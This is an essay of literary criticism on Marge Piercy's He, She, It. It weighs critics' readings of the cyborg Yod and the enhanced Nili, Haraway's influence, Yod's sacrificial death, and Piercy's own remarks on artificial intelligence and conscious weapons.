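Like Yod, Nili is partly made to order. The best defence of Malkah's choice is that the women who altered Nili were raising a member of their own community. They live with similar alterations and share the dangers the alterations are meant to meet. Avram, by contrast, doesn't carry a bomb in his own body or expect to take Yod's place.

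Malkah is a better example of her own principle than Nili is. At seventy-two, she chooses to have her body improved in the Black Zone, knowing what she is agreeing to and able to turn it down. Few readers would object to turning people into "partial machines" if everyone chose it as Malkah does. Nili's alterations need defending because she was too young to accept or refuse them.

Nili also appeals to Donna Haraway, whose essay "A Manifesto for Cyborgs" (1985) influenced the novel. Haraway uses the cyborg to represent the blurred line between humans and machines, and argues that feminists should use technology instead of retreating to nature. Kluchin reports that Haraway later chose Nili over Yod as her example of a cyborg from the novel. This is a little surprising, because Yod blurs the line at least as much. Kluchin adds that Nili is less of a rebel against tradition than Haraway makes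 her, since she is a devout Jew who hopes to rebuild Jerusalem.

### Whether Piercy prefers the natural body

The preference for Nili has led some critics to suspect that Piercy is less comfortable with artificial people than she seems. According to a College of Charleston class discussion, *Graham, Piercy, and Embodiment 10/4*, a critic named Graham claims that the novel keeps a "nostalgia for the integrity of the 'natural' body". This is probably Elaine Graham, whose *Representations of the Post/Human* (2002) covers both the golem legend and Haraway's cyborg, according to the publisher's summary (UBC Press). On this view, Piercy borrows Haraway's cyborg but still longs for the whole, unaltered body, a longing Haraway wanted feminists to give up.

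Other critics offer evidence for a similar view. Botelho cites Elissa Gurman, who finds that Piercy stresses Nili's "traditional humanity and traditional femininity", including an uncomplicated motherhood, and says little about what enhancement does to a person's mind. Fink notes that Nili sweats, smells and gets dirty, while Yod's skin is flawless and his hands are always dry. Fink thinks this is ultimately why Nili survives and becomes Malkah's right path. Yod himself tells Shira, "you belong to the earth and I don't".

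Shira rejects this idea whenever Yod raises it. After reading *Frankenstein*, he decides that he too is a monster and unnatural. She replies that everyone is unnatural now, pointing to the socket in her own skull and the clock in her cornea, Malkah's twice-rebuilt eyes, Avram's artificial heart and Gadi's artificial kidney. Yod, she says, is only "a purer form of what we're all tending towards". She also tells him that their bodies are made of the same elements. Templeton's essay in Reactor calls Piercy's choice of the word "cyborg" for Yod telling. The word puts him on the same scale as Shira and Malkah, though further along.

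The novel also portrays Yod sympathetically, which is hard to reconcile with the view that he should never have existed because he is artificial. Shira decides to treat him "as a person, fully, because he was nothing less". Even Avram, who thinks he owns Yod, calls him a person, though not a human one. Kluchin finds that Yod and the golem Joseph often seem more human than the humans around them. Booker considers the novel much more favorable to technology than Piercy's earlier *Woman on the Edge of Time* (1976), whose good society lives closer to nature.

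The students in the class discussion disagree about what Yod's death shows. One thinks it supports Graham, because the explosion literally breaks up his body. This is weak evidence, because Yod explodes due to a bomb Avram built into him, which has no bearing on whether a natural body is better. Another student asks what "natural" can still mean when people have replacement organs, and wonders whether readers accept Nili because she started out human or because Yod has prepared them for her.

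In another of the college's class discussions, *He, She, It 9/29*, several students judge Nili more human than Yod, mostly because a woman gave birth to her. One of them adds that Nili has a community, while Yod is alone. Another student objects that Shira's own father was, as she jokes, a test tube, and that a man and a woman made Yod together. If the characters respect unusual births in Shira's family, they have little reason not to respect Yod's.

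Yod's isolation explains the preference for Nili better than his artificial body does. Nili grew up among people like herself who loved her and asked her to serve a cause they shared, whereas Yod woke up in a laboratory as someone's property, and his nine predecessors were dead. Graham may well be right about Piercy's taste in bodies, and the novel does linger on Nili's sweat. But someone can prefer natural bodies without thinking it wrong to make artificial people, and none of the characters' main arguments depends on this preference.

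The plot supports a total rejection more than the arguments do. Piercy never shows an artificial person whose makers wanted him for his own sake, and by the end Yod is dead and Joseph is inert clay. By destroying the logs, Shira makes it harder for anyone to build a cyborg, even someone who would free him at once. Her reason applies only to making a being who would serve her, so she goes further than it requires. A cautious person might still destroy them, because Shira can't tell who would find them next.

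### The artificial man who dies for the town

Another complaint is that Piercy treats Yod as a person for most of the book and then as expendable. The entry *Piercy, Marge* in The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction comes close to this when it calls the likeness between the android and the golem "essentially metaphorical", especially in the closing pages, where the android sacrifices himself to save a Jewish commune. This is mainly a literary criticism, that Yod's death serves the comparison with the golem more than it follows from what he is. In the Jewish Women's Archive's *An Interview with Marge Piercy* (2017), Piercy says she had wanted to write a golem story ever since her grandmother told her about the golem, and worked out how when she connected it with AI. The legend came first, but she also researched AI at length and consulted the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology,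 which suggests that she wanted Yod to be more than a symbol.

The moral version of the complaint is more serious. Tikva survives because it had a conscious weapon, and the characters conclude that such weapons are wrong only after Yod has saved them. He dies, and the town keeps the benefit. Fink notes that by the end the male characters are all dead or absent, while the women have formed friendships and political alliances. This happier ending has no place for Yod, and his death makes it possible.

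Admiring Yod for dying is also uncomfortable. One student in the September discussion says that his willingness to sacrifice himself makes him more human. Botelho finds a similar pattern in *Battlestar Galactica*, where the machines finally become what they wanted to be by giving up immortality. This seems a harsh test, since human beings don't have to die to count as persons.

But the complaint applies to only half of what Yod does. His mission to Y-S saves the town, while destroying the laboratory does nothing for Tikva's defence and may weaken it. If Piercy had wanted a loyal servant who gives his life for his masters, she could have ended with the attack on Y-S, but she has Yod also take away the town's means of using anyone else as it used him. This doesn't make his death fair, and Malkah's guilt about her part suggests that Piercy doesn't expect readers to think it is.

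### What Piercy has said about AI

Piercy takes these questions seriously outside the novel. In the 2017 interview, she calls AI "potentially useful and potentially dangerous" and says that its use depends on who controls it, who pays for it and what it is for. She suspects it will be used increasingly in war. She also expects machines to approach consciousness sooner than people imagine, and asks whether shooting down such a machine would be murder, whether the machine would be a slave, and whether people should free it.

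Piercy is asking how to treat a conscious machine that already exists. She isn't discussing Yod's decision or Shira's, so none of this explains the ending, where they have to decide whether anyone should make another. Someone could believe that people must free every conscious machine and still think it wrong to build one, or could think it acceptable to build one as long as it is free from the start.

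Piercy's remarks fit an objection to control better than an objection to artificial life as such, because someone who thought all AI wrong would not call it useful. In an earlier conversation with Bisson, in *Living off the Grid*, she lists "more deadly and more automated weapon systems" among the things people should stop fighting for more of. She is objecting to weapons in general and doesn't mention conscious ones.

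### What one refusal can achieve

The refusal binds only the people who make it. Shira can destroy some notes, but that can't stop a corporation from building its own cyborg. A worldwide ban already forbids anyone to build something like Yod, and Avram, a single scientist in a small town, built him anyway. Y-S wanted the cyborg for itself, so it evidently didn't expect the ban to get in its way, and no national governments are left to force a corporation to comply.

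Shira and Yod can make building another cyborg slower and more expensive. A corporation starting without Avram's records might have to repeat many of his nine failures, including the violent ones. Yod's death at Y-S probably also helps, because it leaves the company with no intact cyborg to take apart and study.

But the two explosions can't destroy the knowledge that a conscious cyborg is possible. Y-S knew enough about Yod to threaten a town to get him, and its survivors may tell others or try to build their own cyborg. Malkah, who knows how to make a cyborg stable, is still alive and staying with experts in altering human bodies. She regrets what she did and is unlikely to repeat it, but she could change her mind or be forced to help.

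These limits matter more for Yod's refusal than for Shira's. Yod wants there to be no more weapons like him, so he fails if anyone builds another. Shira mainly wants to avoid making someone to serve her, so she succeeds as soon as she gives up the plan, even if a corporation later builds a cyborg.

Avram could reply that refusing is irresponsible if an enemy won't refuse as well. A multi with an army of cyborgs could overrun Tikva, whose people would suffer for Shira's principles. Tikva has some other defences, including Nili's training and its new allies in the Black Zone and the Glop. It is hard to say whether these would be enough, because Piercy never has the town face such an army. Yod destroys the laboratory just as he cripples Y-S, and Shira destroys the logs months later, when no attack is expected, so nobody in Tikva has to give up a conscious weapon while the town still needs one.
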